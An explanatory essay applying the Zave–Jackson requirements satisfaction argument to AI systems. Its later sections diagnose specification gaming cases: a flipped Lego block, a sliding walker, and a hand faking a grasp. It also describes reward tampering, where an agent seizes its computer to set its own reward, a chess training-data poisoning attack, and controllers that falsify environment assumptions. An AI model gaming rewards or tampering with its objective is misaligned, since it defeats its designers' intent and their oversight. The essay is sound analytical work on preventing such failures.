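# The Zave–Jackson requirements satisfaction argument applied to AI specification

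## What the satisfaction argument says

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that establishes what people need from a computer system and turns those needs into a description programmers can build from. In the 1990s two of its researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, proposed a test for whether such a description is right. It passes only if, together with true statements about the world in which the system will run, it logically guarantees what people want. Zave and Jackson gave the test its full form in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, and it fits on one line:

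W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, the condition in the world that people want the system to bring about. S is the specification, which describes how the system behaves at its boundary with the world. W is the set of world assumptions, statements about the world that hold whatever the system does. The sign ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S. Engineers call the case for this claim a satisfaction argument, and the course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) call the line itself the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. The letter for W varies. The 1997 paper uses K, Jackson writing alone uses E, and *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which applies the argument to machine learning, uses D.

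The test addresses mistakes that checking a program against its specification cannot expose. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) contrasted two ways for a computer system to fail. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine failed through fairly ordinary programming errors. In many other cases, the hardware works and the program meets its specification, but the outcome is still bad because someone misunderstood what the customer needed or got the facts about the system's environment wrong. Zave concludes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, her own account of the work, that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

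### Machine, environment and what they share

The machine is the computer system that engineers are building, including any component that learns its behaviour from data. The environment is the part of the world that the machine affects and in which people judge its results. In one of Jackson's examples, a lift, the machine is only the computer that controls the equipment. The environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor and winding gear, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The boundary between machine and environment depends on what the engineers are building. For engineers building an operating system kernel, the programs running on the same computer are part of the environment.

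The machine and its environment interact only through shared phenomena, the events and states in which both take part. When the controller switches the lift motor on, a single event happens in both the computer and the motor switch, even if the programmers and the switch manufacturer have different names for it. Similarly, a floor sensor being on is a state of both a device in the shaft and a bit in the computer's memory. Many other phenomena are private to one side. The machine doesn't register a passenger giving up and walking off, and people in the lobby don't need to know the position of the computer's disk heads. Shared phenomena also differ in which side controls them. The machine controls the motor switch, but only the environment can change the sensor.

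Customers usually care about phenomena that the machine does not share. They want the lift to come when they press the button, but the machine does not share the position of the lift car. Jackson explains that a computer can still guarantee the result because fixed properties of the environment link what the machine does to what the customer wants. In his lift, the sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, without measuring the car's position.

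Sometimes no such chain exists. Suppose the customer wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell passengers apart, so no program could do this, and the customer has to change the equipment or drop the requirement. Jackson calls changing the equipment "environment engineering" and puts it outside software development.

### Facts and wishes

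Jackson borrows two terms from grammar. An indicative statement describes what is the case, such as "If the motor stops while the car is rising, the car will rise another 8 inches." An optative statement expresses a wish, such as "The lift shall come to the floor where someone pressed the button." W consists of indicative statements. R and S are both optative, but R concerns the environment at large, while S concerns the machine's behaviour at the boundary.

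The mood of a statement determines what engineers may do with it. Van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that people can negotiate or weaken a wish, but not a fact. Mistaking a wish for a fact is dangerous because nobody then builds anything to make it come true.

According to Jackson, W has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is in operation. New systems change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict, and a wrong prediction leaves a false statement in W. A reader might instead take W to describe the world before the machine arrives, because the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on the 1997 paper, defines indicative statements as describing the environment "without or in spite of the machine".

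R may mention anything in the environment. S is more restricted, because a programmer has to be able to build from it without knowing anything about lifts. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) require that S mention only shared phenomena, constrain only what the machine directly controls, and never refer to the future, since the machine can act only on what has already happened.

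Jackson and Zave's worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, with the requirement that entries never exceed payments. This requirement is not a specification, because the machine gets a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier but not when the visitor enters, and it cannot make anyone insert a coin. But the machine can lock the barrier, and a visitor must push the barrier before each entry. Jackson and Zave therefore replace the requirement with a stronger one, that pushes never exceed coins, and derive from it a rule a programmer can implement: once pushes equal coins, lock the barrier before the next push. The machine has time to lock it because hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Without the damping, the same software could lock the barrier too late and let visitors in without paying.

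### A handbrake that releases itself

Van Lamsweerde's running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake so that the driver need not do it by hand. The brake should come off when the driver wants to set off. A wish is about as private as a phenomenon can be, and no wire carries it to the computer, so in this design the controller infers it from the motor. Written out in order, the argument looks like this:

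| Part | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R | HandbrakeReleased ↔ DriverWantsToStart | The brake is off exactly when the driver wants to set off |
| W1 | DriverWantsToStart ↔ AccelerationPedalPressed | Drivers press the accelerator when, and only when, they want to set off |
| W2 | AccelerationPedalPressed ↔ MotorRaising | The motor speeds up when, and only when, someone presses the accelerator |
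| W3 | MotorRaising ↔ motor.Regime = 'up' | The sensor reading matches the motor |
| S | motor.Regime = 'up' → handBrakeCtrl = 'off' | When the reading is "up", the controller sends "off" |
| W4 | handBrakeCtrl = 'off' ↔ HandbrakeReleased | The brake follows the signal |

Suppose the driver wants to set off. By W1 the driver presses the accelerator, by W2 the motor speeds up, and by W3 the reading goes to "up". By S the controller then sends "off", and by W4 the brake comes off. This proves half of R. The other half, that the brake comes off *only* when the driver wants to set off, also needs the converse of S, that the controller sends "off" only when the reading is "up". Van Lamsweerde leaves this half as a single step, but with the extra rule the chain also runs backwards, from the released brake to the driver's wish.

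W2 is false on a hot day, when the air conditioning starts and the motor speeds up although nobody has touched the pedal. The sensor correctly reads "up", the controller sends "off" as S requires, and the brake comes off although the driver doesn't want to move. If the car is on a slope, it can roll. The controller would pass a test against S, and it would also pass a test of the narrower requirement that the brake comes off whenever the motor speeds up. Someone would find the fault only by writing R in terms of what the driver wants, writing down W2, and then asking whether a motor ever speeds up for another reason.

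Van Lamsweerde offers two fixes. The designers can narrow the condition so that the brake releases when the motor speeds up and the air conditioning is not running, which requires a signal from the air conditioning to the controller. Or they can stop relying on the motor and give the driver a button or a voice command. In either case, the description of the problem has to include the air conditioning, even though it seems unrelated to handbrakes.

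### What else must hold

A valid proof of R from W and S is only one of the five conditions under which the 1997 paper counts requirements work as complete. Jureta (2015) quotes them in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. First, people have checked that R is acceptable to the customer and expresses everything the customer wants from the project. Second, they have checked that W is true of the environment. Third, S mentions and constrains only what a specification may. Fourth, there is a proof of R from W and S. Fifth, there is a proof that W and S are consistent.

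The checks on R and W must be informal, because the physical world is not a formal system and almost any general statement about it has exceptions. Jackson's remedy is the designation, a written rule for recognising what a term refers to. He illustrates the need for it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator actually showed whether current was on in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had defined precisely what "valve shut" meant.

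If W is false, a system can fail to meet its requirements even when the derivation is valid. Van Lamsweerde cites a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane that is aquaplaning moves without its wheels turning. W only has to be true across the operational domain, the range of conditions under which engineers claim that the system meets its requirements. As an example of a limit on that range, Van Lamsweerde gives the hypothesis that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°.

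S must be something a machine can do. Nobody could build a controller that releases the brake one second before the driver presses the pedal, even though specifying this might make the proof succeed.

The test is worthless unless W and S are consistent, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose W includes the claims that the motor reading will at some point go to "up" and that the brake signal is never "off", while S requires the controller to send "off" whenever the reading is "up". These cannot all be true, so W, S ⊢ R holds for any R, including the requirement that the brake never comes off. Jureta notes that without the consistency condition, every inconsistent specification becomes a solution. Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005), in *A roadmap of problem frames research*, regard this as a pathological case that designers will not meet if they build S constructively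 from a description of the world. That seems right for a turnstile, but less obviously so for a long specification with many contributors, where two clauses can conflict without anyone having read both.

Jackson also insists that W and S must entail R, not merely imply it. One could simply assert the implication "if W and S, then R", but it would then be another unexamined claim about the environment, separate from W. Entailment requires R to follow from W and S alone. If the proof depends on motors speeding up only when someone presses the accelerator, that assumption has to appear in W, where someone who knows that air conditioning can also speed up a motor can object to it. This strict standard may not suit AI. Van Lamsweerde concedes that the argument gets much more complicated when a requirement need hold in only some percentage of cases, and Bennaceur and colleagues observe that S is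 often underspecified for a system that learns from data.

### From specification to program

In 2000 Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave published *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, which Zave describes as a condensed version of the earlier material. It makes a second step explicit. Once S exists, somebody has to write a program P that runs on a computing platform M, and the two together must satisfy the specification:

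M, P ⊢ S

M is the platform, meaning the given hardware and system software, not the whole machine. Combining the two steps shows that R follows from W, M and P. Because S connects the two steps, a requirements engineer can argue from S to R without reading any code, and a programmer can argue from P to S without knowing anything about car drivers. In the handbrake case, the car would still roll even if the programmers' step were perfect.

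The division causes problems if developers attend only to their own half. In his keynote paper *The World and the Machine*, Jackson (1995) argued that software development has to balance concern with the world against concern with the machine, and that this sometimes means fighting deeply ingrained habits. Cox and colleagues list the "denials" he identified, which are developers' reasons for attending to the solution and neglecting the world around it. One is denial by prior knowledge and another is vagueness.

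### Problem frames

Jackson introduced problem frames in 1995 as a method for keeping attention on the world outside the machine. A problem diagram shows the machine as one box, each relevant part of the world (a domain) as another, and the requirement as a dashed oval. Each line between boxes is labelled with the phenomena the two sides share and which side controls them. For the handbrake, the boxes are the controller, the car and the driver. The oval is connected to the driver's actions and the car's brake but not to the controller, which makes it harder to mistake a statement about the software for a requirement.

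The type of a domain limits which assumptions about it W can safely include. A causal domain, such as the car, responds predictably. A lexical domain consists of data. A biddable domain consists of people, whom a designer can instruct but not compel. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions that people or devices will behave in ways the machine cannot enforce, and he classes them as prescriptive. Zave and Jackson instead class assumptions as descriptive domain knowledge, as *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes. The proof is the same on either view, but in practice an expectation like W1 may require extra work, such as writing a procedure for drivers to follow.

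A frame is a template for a class of software problems that share the same structure. Jackson described five basic frames. In a required behaviour problem, the machine keeps some part of the world in a certain condition. In a commanded behaviour problem, it follows an operator's orders, and van Lamsweerde places the handbrake controller in this class. The other three frames cover displaying information about the world, editing documents and similar workpieces, and transforming input data into output.

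Each frame comes with an outline of the argument that the designer must make. For required behaviour, the designer says how the machine will behave, then how the controlled domain behaves, and concludes that the required behaviour will result. Cox and colleagues give the example of a device that should not run for more than two hours without a break. The machine sends "off" after two hours (S), the device stops on that command (W), and so it never overruns (R). The argument also needs W to say that the device stays off until the machine switches it on again, which their description of the device leaves out and which would be false if the casing had a manual switch.

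### Terms from AI research

AI developers often define a task without writing an S in Jackson's sense. Instead, they write a task specification, a broad term for the reward, training environment and instructions that together define the task. The reward function is the rule for computing the score that training pushes a learning agent to raise. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that meets the literal task specification without producing the outcome the designers intended. Outer alignment is a match between the objective that designers give an AI and what they want. It does not cover whether the trained AI pursues that objective.

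Matching these terms to W, S and R takes some interpretation, and "specification" is the word most likely to cause confusion. S describes what the machine must do, in terms of phenomena the machine shares with the environment. A reward function only scores what happens, and the score can depend on things the machine cannot sense.

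## Writing the argument for an AI system

Engineers can write a satisfaction argument for a system with a learned component in much the same order as for a lift or a handbrake. Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner list the steps in *Gathering Requirements*, lecture slides from a 2023 Carnegie Mellon University course. Developers identify the parts of the environment and the machine, state a requirement about the environment, find the interface between the environment and the machine, write down their assumptions, develop a strong enough specification, and check the argument. If it fails, they start again.

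Their main example is a lane-keeping assistant for cars. R is that the car must not veer out of its lane. W includes the assumptions that the sensors report the lane accurately, that the driver responds to warnings and that the steering wheel works. S is that the lane detector accurately identifies lane markings in the camera image and the controller sends the correct steering commands. Unlike the specification of Jackson and Zave's turnstile, this one doesn't give a programmer enough to build from, because "accurately identifies lane markings" only restates the lane detector's task.

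### State R about the world

Kang and Kästner require that R mention only things in the world. A learned system's score, such as 95% accuracy on a test set, can't serve as R because it describes a program and a file of examples. A lane detector could reach that score and the car could still drift off the road.

R can fall short of the ideal and still be about the world. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2021), which rewrites Jackson's formula for systems with AI components, gives the example of software that diagnoses tumours from scans. Ideally the software would always be right, but nobody can build that, so its users would probably accept software that does as well as a good physician. In other projects, R is barely defined at the start. A manufacturer with a lot of data about a machine may ask for an AI that "improves operations" without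 choosing between better products, faster set-up and lower energy use. Lavazza and Morasca observe that in such cases the data end up determining the requirement.

Requirements for AI often include a percentage, and these are easy to write badly. In *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, Chopra (2012) calls a requirement falsifiable if someone watching the running system can tell when the system has violated it. "Order goods within two days in 60% of cases" is not falsifiable, because it leaves open which cases to count. Adding "each month" makes it falsifiable. By the same standard, "detect 99% of stop signs" needs a time period and a set of roads.

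### Draw the boundary

The machine could be the learned model alone, or the model together with the surrounding code and the chips it runs on. A wider boundary leaves more to specify, but *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* argues that it can make the job easier. Its author is an engineer who works on formal verification, the mathematical proof that programs meet their specifications.

A proof about a program normally relies on definitions of the programming language and the processor's instructions. These can be much longer than the description of what the program is for, perhaps a book compared with a page, and a mistake in them can invalidate the proof. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmers may have assumed that this returns a harmless default value. The compiler, which translates the program for the processor, may follow a definition that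 permits any behaviour after such an error, including the removal of safety checks. The program and the compiler could each be proved correct under their own definitions and still be unsafe together.

The engineer's remedy is to include the compiler and the processor in the proof and verify everything as a unit. If two layers are inconsistent in a way that affects the overall result, one of the proofs will fail. The intermediate definitions become steps in a larger proof, so an auditor has to trust only the top and bottom specifications. The engineer's projects include an internet-connected lightbulb with a single proof covering all its digital parts, and a garage-door opener with a proof covering the software.

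The essay does not use W, S and R, but its argument is easy to put in those terms. "The compiler follows the language definition" moves out of W, where it was an assumption, and becomes something engineers prove about the machine. They can prove it because people designed compilers to follow rules, but assumptions about drivers and weather have to stay in W. The engineer also concedes that the top-level specification remains hard to get right, and that these proofs assume perfect knowledge of the layer underneath, whereas AI agents will face uncertainty and even hostile platforms.

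### Place the data, the measures and the reward

If nobody can write down how to recognise a stop sign, it is unclear what S should contain. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that S consist of the measures developers use to evaluate the system, the values they will accept for those measures, and the facts about the system's use that justify those values. Berry also includes the training data in S and places the data at the interface between machine and environment.

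Berry illustrates this with two systems that pick out images containing stop signs. One collects images for training other software, and the other runs in a self-driving vehicle. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and that the system returns 400 images, of which 190 really do. Berry calculates three measures:

- Recall, the share of the correct images that the system returns, is 190/200, or 95%.
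- Precision, the share of the returned images that are correct, is 190/400, or 47.5%.
- Summarization, Berry's term for the share of the input that the system removes, is 600/1,000, or 60%.

Berry thinks these values are not bad for collecting training images. More than half of the returned images are wrong, but people have time to look through them and discard the 210 mistakes. They check 400 images instead of the 1,000 they would search by hand, so they look at about two images for every sign they find instead of five.

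The recall is harder to excuse, because people checking the output cannot recover the ten images that the system missed. Berry's criterion is that recall after checking should be higher than people achieve doing the whole task by hand. He guesses that people achieve about 99%, but notes that this needs testing. If he is right, the example's 95% recall fails his own criterion.

In a moving vehicle, no one has time to check. With a precision of 47.5%, more than half of the car's stops would be for signs that aren't there, and surprised drivers could hit it from behind. Berry therefore requires both recall and precision to be at least as high as a person's, which is difficult because in many algorithms raising one lowers the other. The same program trained on the same data would have the same scores in both uses, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is good enough. This is why Berry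 includes the context in S.

Berry gives both systems the same R, to return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would. This describes output more than Kang and Kästner's rule allows. Alternatively, the first system could be required to produce a clean and complete set of training images, and the second to make the car stop at stop signs without causing collisions. The vehicle's need for high precision then follows from its R and a fact in W about the drivers behind it.

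Berry's S is also not a specification in Jackson's strict sense, because it compares the machine's output with labels that people have given the images, and the machine can't access those labels while it is running. Developers can use S as an acceptance test, but they can't build the machine from it.

Neither Berry nor Lavazza and Morasca discuss reward, so the following version for an agent trained by reward extends their scheme and is not their own:

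| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| S | The agent acts so that the computed score is high |
| W | The score is high only if the outcome holds |
| R | The outcome holds |

The proof takes one step and depends entirely on W. W must be the claim that the score is high only if the outcome holds. The converse, that the score is high whenever the outcome holds, doesn't help the proof, because the score could still be high for some other reason. Developers may find the converse easier to check, since they can run a few good examples through the reward function. W must also hold for anything the agent might do, including behaviour that the developers never imagined.

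This version separates two ways to fail. If the statement in W is false, the agent can satisfy S without producing the outcome, which is a failure of outer alignment. If training produces an agent that does not pursue a high score, the agent does not satisfy S, even if the reward function is perfect.

### Write down W

Berry's W has to include that the training data are true and representative of the real world. Lavazza and Morasca explain that developers turn to AI because they cannot describe the environment well enough to program a solution. Nobody can fully explain how the shapes in a scan relate to the kinds of tumour, or say which legal chess positions are likely to come up in real games. The training data take the place of that missing description, so the argument depends heavily on them, even though they are only a small sample of what the environment can produce.

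Test data must also be representative, as a variation on Berry's figures shows. A fifth of his 1,000 images contained a stop sign, and the system wrongly returned 210 of the other 800, or about 26%. Suppose that only one in a hundred images from a car's camera contains a sign, and that the system's error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 images, it would return nine or ten of the ten with signs and about 260 of the 990 without. Its precision would fall from 47.5% to less than 4%, even though the system is unchanged and every test image was labeled correctly.

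Data can also mislead because someone has tampered with them. Lavazza and Morasca describe an attacker who wants to beat a chess program and slips games into its training data in which a player makes a particular weak move and then wins. The program learns to make that move, but its overall accuracy stays acceptable, so its developers probably won't notice. The attacker can then steer a game towards the position where the program will blunder.

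Kang and Kästner add assumptions about people, sensors and the stability of the environment. The system itself can undermine some of these. In their example, predictive policing software repeatedly acts on the environment and changes it, so earlier assumptions may no longer hold. They advise developers to watch for anything unrealistic in W, such as the assumption that the model will produce no false positives.

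Berry calls the truth of the whole formula empirical, even though it looks like logic, because W and R are about the real world. Whether a program's code implements S is a logical question, but logic alone cannot settle whether the system will meet its requirements in the world. For a learned system, S includes training data, which are also about the world, so the truth of S is empirical too.

### Decide how strong the link can be

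Lavazza and Morasca keep strict entailment (⊢) but limit where it applies. They divide the data into cases that the system handles correctly, where the entailment holds, and cases where it fails. Accuracy is the share of cases in the first group. They attribute failures in conventional software to errors in specification or implementation, but regard some failures in learned systems as unavoidable. The division is of limited use because a case can be assigned to a group only after someone has checked whether the system handled it correctly. It gives a success rate for the checked cases but no way to tell which group a new case belongs to.

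*Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner, 2008) proposes changing the sign itself. The paper is about software in general, but its objections to the original formula apply even more strongly to AI. One is that under the formula a system either satisfies R or does not, so the formula cannot express how satisfied customers are. Another is that it cannot rank two specifications that both satisfy R. If customers want answers within two seconds and prefer them faster, a system that takes half a second is better than one that takes a full second, but the formula does not distinguish them.

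They also object that ordinary entailment is monotonic, meaning that new information can never undo a conclusion. Suppose an engineer working on the handbrake controller adds the effect of air conditioning to W but leaves in the old assumption that only the pedal speeds up the motor. W is now inconsistent, yet the proof of R is still valid, and only the separate consistency check would reveal the problem.

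Jureta and colleagues replace ⊢ with a defeasible relation, written |~, under which a conclusion stands only until someone finds a good enough reason against it. Learning about the air conditioning would then defeat the argument directly. But engineers no longer have a proof that the system will meet its requirements, only enough evidence to accept the claim given what they currently know.

Their version also divides requirements into compulsory and optional ones and adds the customers' preferences. The engineer looks for a specification that meets all the compulsory requirements and as many optional ones as feasible, and that ranks as high as possible on the preferences. Some goals, such as making it convenient to book a flight, are too vague to measure, so the engineer has to choose a measurable stand-in, such as the number of screens in the booking form, and justify the choice. That justification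 can fail if customers turn out to care only about the length of the form. A reward function often relies on such a stand-in. W must then include the assumption that the score is high only if the outcome holds, and this assumption can be defeated in the same way.

Chopra defends the original formula against these changes. He agrees that customers have optional requirements and preferences, but argues that these matter before the engineering starts. If one requirement is compulsory and another is optional, the engineer can decide to meet the first alone or both. To check whether a design meets both, the engineer has to treat both as compulsory. Chopra calls the chosen requirements the designated set, and every requirement in it has equal status. This seems logically right, but it leaves the engineer no way to rank two designs that meet the same set, unless the customer turns the preference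 into a stricter requirement.

Chopra mainly criticises a group of proposals for adaptive systems, which change their behaviour as conditions change. Some of these proposals use flexible requirements, such as that a smart fridge should communicate with "as many" food packages "as possible". Chopra objects that nobody could show that the fridge had violated this requirement. Others have the system reason about its own requirements while it runs, which he considers absurd because a solution cannot reason about the problem it solves. He thinks the original formula already handles adaptation. Engineers prepare several pairs of W and S that each satisfy the same R, and a controller monitors the environment and switches to the S that fits current conditions. For example, a handbrake controller could have one rule for when the air conditioning is on and another for when it is off.

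This works when engineers can list the relevant conditions in advance. Chopra holds that a system cannot adapt to a contingency it was not built to handle, but that claim is harder to defend for learned systems, which are trained to behave acceptably in cases that nobody listed. His distinction between requirements and user input remains more useful. If a user tells a program what kind of service to find, that instruction is input. The requirement is that the program find a matching service or report failure within a set time. A prompt to an AI agent could likewise be considered input.

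Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, takes nearly the opposite position for agents built on large language models. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is too vague to serve as a specification, so Park has the agent produce S at run time by combining the request with company policies, manuals and records of earlier work. The agent then acts, verifies the result and adds what it has learned to W before the next round. After booking a train, for example, it looks for a confirmation email instead of assuming the booking went through, and the traveller approves the final itinerary. Park replaces the single proof of R with gradual convergence towards R. However, Park assumes this convergence without deriving it, and the two case studies are conceptual. Checking afterwards is also a weaker safeguard when the agent cannot reverse what it has done.

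### Goals that the machine forms for itself

Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Superintelligence Safety*. They treat as a requirements problem the danger that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, will pursue a badly stated goal. Their examples are King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips.

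In both the original formula and the version by Jureta and colleagues, all the goals belong to the people who want the system. Some methods for designing software agents assign goals to the machine, but the designers fix these in advance. Kaindl and Ferdigg expect a superintelligence to form new goals while running, and they find no formulation that covers this. They propose a new formulation that would include both people's goals and the machine's, require the two to be aligned, and allow the machine to change its own goals.

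Kaindl and Ferdigg do not give this formulation, but they sort Bostrom's methods of control by whether existing theory can handle them. Methods that limit what an AI can do, such as confining it or shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity, can go into a specification as ordinary constraints, while methods that shape its goals appear to go beyond current theory. Kaindl and Ferdigg also doubt that anyone can specify requirements for a superintelligence perfectly, and they point out that a malevolent one might ignore even a perfect specification.

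The original formula may not need to include the machine's goals. If the machine keeps to S and W is true, its goals make no difference to the proof. The hard part is showing that a machine that forms its own goals will keep to S, which belongs to the step from program to specification, M, P ⊢ S. Kaindl and Ferdigg treat the superintelligence as a black box, which makes this step especially difficult. Their objection is stronger against W, because a machine that pursues its own goals could change people's behaviour or disable a sensor, after which assumptions that were supposed to hold whatever the machine does would be false.

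In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (2020), Kaindl and Ferdigg planned to collect requirements from the public through online questionnaires and draft a safety specification from the answers. They left the new formulation as a challenge, and the abstract of their 2023 journal version still says only that the problem "may" call for one. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) notes that older methods assume engineers write goals and plans by hand, whereas prompts and tool descriptions shape the behaviour of today's agents. It found no earlier empirical study of how developers work out requirements for such systems.

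## Finding which part failed when an AI games its specification

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an analysis from the AI company DeepMind, draws on about 60 cases. In one, designers wanted an agent controlling a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it, and collected the reward.

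Krakovna and colleagues identify three challenges. Designers have to capture the human idea of the task in a reward function. They have to avoid mistaken assumptions about the domain, or build agents that correct such mistakes instead of exploiting them. They also have to prevent reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever represents its objective, such as the stored reward function or its users' preferences.

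A critic asked why anyone who had faithfully captured the human concept would need to worry about the other two problems. Krakovna replied that the problems are complementary. Even with a reward function that captured the task perfectly, developers would have to implement it using correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from tampering with it. She added that the analysis was an introduction for machine learning researchers, not an attempt at a principled breakdown. The analysis does not use W, S and R, but the formula leads to much the same conclusion as her reply, that getting R right is not enough if W is false.

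### Four questions

Suppose the requirement R states what people want, the machine meets its specification S, the domain assumptions W are true, and W and S together entail R. Then people get what they want. When they don't, at least one of these four conditions has failed, and an investigator can check them in turn.

| Question | If the answer is no | Nearest term in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Was R what people wanted? | The designers wrote down the wrong outcome | Failure of outer alignment |
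| Did the machine meet S? | The machine does not behave as specified | Failure of training, or an ordinary bug |
| Was W true? | The argument relied on something false | Failure of outer alignment, if the false statement links the score to the outcome |
| Did W and S ever entail R? | The argument had a gap even on paper | Failure of outer alignment |

Developers of AI systems seldom write the argument down, so the investigator usually has to reconstruct it, starting with the specification, S. If S is that the agent acts to get a high score, an agent that games its reward has met S and the fault is elsewhere, but the same behaviour may violate S if S is the written instruction.

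Whether reward tampering counts as a failure of outer alignment depends on whether "the objective given to an AI" means the reward function as designed or as it runs on a computer. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the designers' ideal, the objective they state, the code that implements it and the objective that the agent's behaviour reveals. Most specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and the stated objective, while tampering exploits a gap between the stated objective and the code. Training can also go wrong when the code is right, for example by producing an agent with a different objective.

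### The DeepMind cases

In the Lego case, R was that the red block should end up on the blue one, which is what the designers wanted. The agent met S because it got its reward. The error was in W, which included the false assumption that the red block's bottom face is high only if the block is on top of the blue one. The agent also had an easier route to the reward than stacking the blocks. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), the simulation study behind the case, describes stacking as a sequence of reaching, grasping and placing in which each step depends on the one before.

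A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. If the robot's score was the distance it covered, W would have to include the assumption that a body with legs can cover ground only by walking. That may be close to true on a real floor, but it was false in the simulator.

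In a third case, developers used people's judgements of whether a simulated hand had grasped an object to train a reward model, a program that predicts such judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object. R was right again, but W failed because it included the false assumption that anything that looked like a grasp was one. Operators could easily make the same kind of mistake with the valve indicator at Three Mile Island.

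The hypothetical traffic system is harder to diagnose because it could fail in several ways. Its designers might assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no bugs or security holes. If the system exploits a bug, W was false. The system might also nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. If R requires that users get where they want to go, R as written still holds after the nudging, and the investigator has to go back to the first question in the table. The designers presumably meant the preferences users would have had without the nudging, and should have specified this in R. Krakovna and colleagues observe that there is no clear line between satisfying preferences and influencing them, which makes this R difficult to write.

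### When the label matters

The Lego failure could equally be classified as a weak specification, S. Let S be that the arm leaves the red block with its bottom face high, and let W contain only true statements about how blocks behave. The machine has then met S, but W and S together do not entail the requirement, R.

For the Lego block, the choice between these two accounts doesn't change the repair. Krakovna and colleagues would add two conditions to the reward: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the blue block's top face. The claim that a high bottom face means a stacked block was used only to connect this score to this outcome.

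If the walking robot's designers blame a weak S, they will probably add a penalty for sliding, which leaves the physics error in the simulator for the next agent to exploit. If they blame W, they will look at the simulator and may then ask which other results depended on it. When W is false, designers can also make repairs outside the reward. In the grasping case, a second camera at another angle would make "looks like a grasp" better evidence of a grasp without changing how people score the videos.

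An investigator can settle most cases by asking whether anything besides this one score relies on the false statement, and whether someone could make the statement true by changing the environment. If both answers are no, either label will do. The label matters in one other case, when the agent itself can change whether the statement is true.

### Assumptions that the agent can make false

W contains only statements that hold whatever the machine does. "The reward function stays as the developers wrote it" does not qualify unless something prevents the agent from altering the computer it runs on. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of a very advanced system that could take over its computer and set its own reward to a high value. The statement might be true when the developers check it and throughout testing, then become false because of something the agent does.

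Researchers in formal methods found the same problem in software that does not learn. In reactive synthesis, a tool automatically builds a controller from assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must provide. The controller usually has to satisfy the implication that if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy this one by breaking an assumption. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that do this.

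In one example, a robot shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle. The robot must keep returning to two opposite corners. The designers assume that the obstacle will keep returning to the other two, so it never blocks the middle permanently. They intend the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. An existing tool instead produced a robot that can move into one of the obstacle's corners and stay there forever. This makes the assumption false, because the obstacle can no longer return to that corner, so the robot satisfies the implication without returning to its own corners.

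Majumdar and colleagues add the condition that, whatever has happened so far, the obstacle must still be able to do what the designers assumed. Their algorithm then finds the intended strategy, and the computation it needs grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as before. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) had already listed this kind of cooperation as a goal for synthesis. In Zave and Jackson's terms, which neither paper uses, the condition is an extra clause in S that protects W. However, the algorithm needs a complete map of the possible states and moves, which nobody has for a traffic system.

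Under the original formula, the robot's trick is not a success, because W is false and the robot has not met R. The problem arises when designers set an automatic search to satisfy the implication itself. A reward can cause a similar problem, because an agent that breaks the link between score and outcome still gets the score.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It proposes design principles that give the agent no incentive to do either as a means to its goal, though the agent might still be able to make the assumption false. This safeguard depends on the machine rather than on W, since it works only if training produces the kind of agent that the design describes.

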